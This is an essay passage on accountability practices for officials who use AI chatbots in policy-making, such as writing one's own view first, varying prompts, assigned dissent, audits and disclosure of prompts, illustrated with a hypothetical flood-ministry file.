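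**Writing one's own judgement first.** Before opening a chatbot, each official spends half an hour writing down the options she would consider and her preliminary view. Comparing these notes with the final paper shows what changed after she used AI, including any option that disappeared. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar practice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Writing first protects independence but doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, so it works best if officials then have to explain any large disagreement with the model.

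**Varying prompts.** Changing the question usually brings up more options than repeating it. Suppose relocation appears in 10% of answers to "Where should we build or repair walls?" and in 40% of answers to "How can we reduce flood damage?" Asking the first question five times would produce it at least once 41% of the time, and asking the second five times would do so 92% of the time. Trying several prompts takes perhaps an hour of an official's time. AlgorithmWatch found it hard to predict which changes of wording would matter, which supports the practice. But an official who tries ten prompts can also pick the answer she likes, as the Korean politicians may have done, so she has to save all ten.

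**Comparing several models** requires a second licence and time to reconcile the answers. Because models share many mistakes, officials will probably learn more from disagreement than from agreement. If one model lists relocation and the other doesn't, officials have a specific question to investigate.

**Assigned dissent.** A ministry assigns one official to argue against the draft. She should work from the original reports, because if she starts from the same AI summary as everyone else, she won't see what it left out. A 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought of more solutions when someone really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate, so the ministry should look for an official who already has doubts. AI may also help. In a 2024 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues, a language model that argued against another AI's recommendation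 showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on it. Using a person takes much more staff time, perhaps two weeks on a large decision, but unlike a chatbot she can press her objection.

In a **later audit**, an auditor picks some decisions a year or two after they were made, checks the records and compares what officials expected with what happened. The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from research on corruption rather than AI. Benjamin Olken reported in 2007 that missing spending on Indonesian village road projects fell by eight percentage points when an audit was certain rather than 4% likely. Villagers knew about the audits in advance, and a ministry would need to announce its audits too. The effect on policy advice could be smaller, because poor judgement is harder to measure than missing money.

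To encourage audits, Caputo would have American courts defer to agencies that had tested their AI against set standards. He would also require a new public procedure when an update to a model effectively changed the rule it applied. This requirement makes sense for software that applies a rule to thousands of cases, but a chatbot used by a minister may not apply a rule that an update could change.

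### Disclosure and candid thinking

If every prompt became public, a minister might stop asking an AI what would happen if she abandoned a village to the sea, even if she needed to know.

Governments already protect candid discussion between ministers and officials. British freedom of information law has exemptions for policy-making and for "free and frank" advice, but officials normally have to weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. American law lets agencies withhold internal deliberations for 25 years. Neither protection justifies failing to keep a record, and governments could treat prompts to AI systems the same way, by keeping them but limiting their disclosure.

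The case for secrecy is weaker for a chatbot's answers than for a human adviser's. One reason to keep advice secret is that an adviser who fears publicity may stop giving honest warnings, but a chatbot has no career to protect. Ministers do have careers to protect, so their questions to a chatbot still need some protection, and publishing the answers would often reveal the questions.

Publishing records of meetings seems to discourage open disagreement, even when publication is delayed by five years. In 1993 members of the interest-rate committee at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, learned that transcripts of their meetings had been kept, and the Fed began to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then voiced less disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity among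 less experienced members, but those members brought more facts and figures to the discussion, and the researchers judged the overall effect to be positive.

A ministry could publish the AI-assisted passages that reached the final paper, let a parliamentary committee read the exploratory prompts in confidence, and release those prompts some years later. The minister would still have to trust the committee not to leak the prompts, as she already does with other secrets.

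### The flood minister's file

Suppose the flood ministry had followed all seven practices. In January, 12 officials list their own options before using a chatbot, and two of them include moving the coastal residents. An analyst then asks a model to compare "walls or repairs", and none of its 50 answers mentions relocation. When the question is how to reduce flood damage, 31 of the same model's 50 answers include relocation. A second model also lists it, and the dissenting official argues that the ministry should estimate its cost. The minister refuses because the estimate would take until June and the budget is due in April.

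A parliamentary committee could then inspect this file:

| Document | What the committee could check |
|---|---|
| The officials' lists from January | Which options people had thought of before using AI |
| Prompts, hidden instructions, source documents and model versions | Who narrowed the question, and whether a rerun gives similar answers |
| All answers from both models | How often relocation appeared, and whether anyone picked only convenient answers |
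| The options paper, with AI passages and edits marked | What the minister read, and who checked the main figures |
| The dissenting memo and the minister's reply | Whether she knew about relocation and why she rejected it |
| A review date and the expected results | Whether the walls performed as the ministry predicted |

The minister can no longer say that her officials didn't propose relocation. The committee might accept that she had no time for costings, but it could ask why nobody had started them in January, when two officials had already raised the idea. It could also call the analyst who wrote "walls or repairs" and ask whether he was following an instruction.

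Preparing the file might take about 15 working days, including ten for the dissenting official. At £400 a day, that would cost £6,000, or 0.001% of the flood budget. The same work would be excessive for a £20,000 footbridge, so a ministry might keep a record of prompts for every decision and use the other practices only for large or irreversible ones.

The file could still omit a chatbot conversation on the minister's own phone. The committee could ask her to confirm in writing that the file includes every chatbot conversation she used to reach the decision. She might forget one, but leaving one out on purpose would put her job at risk, because under Britain's Ministerial Code a minister who knowingly misleads parliament should offer to resign.
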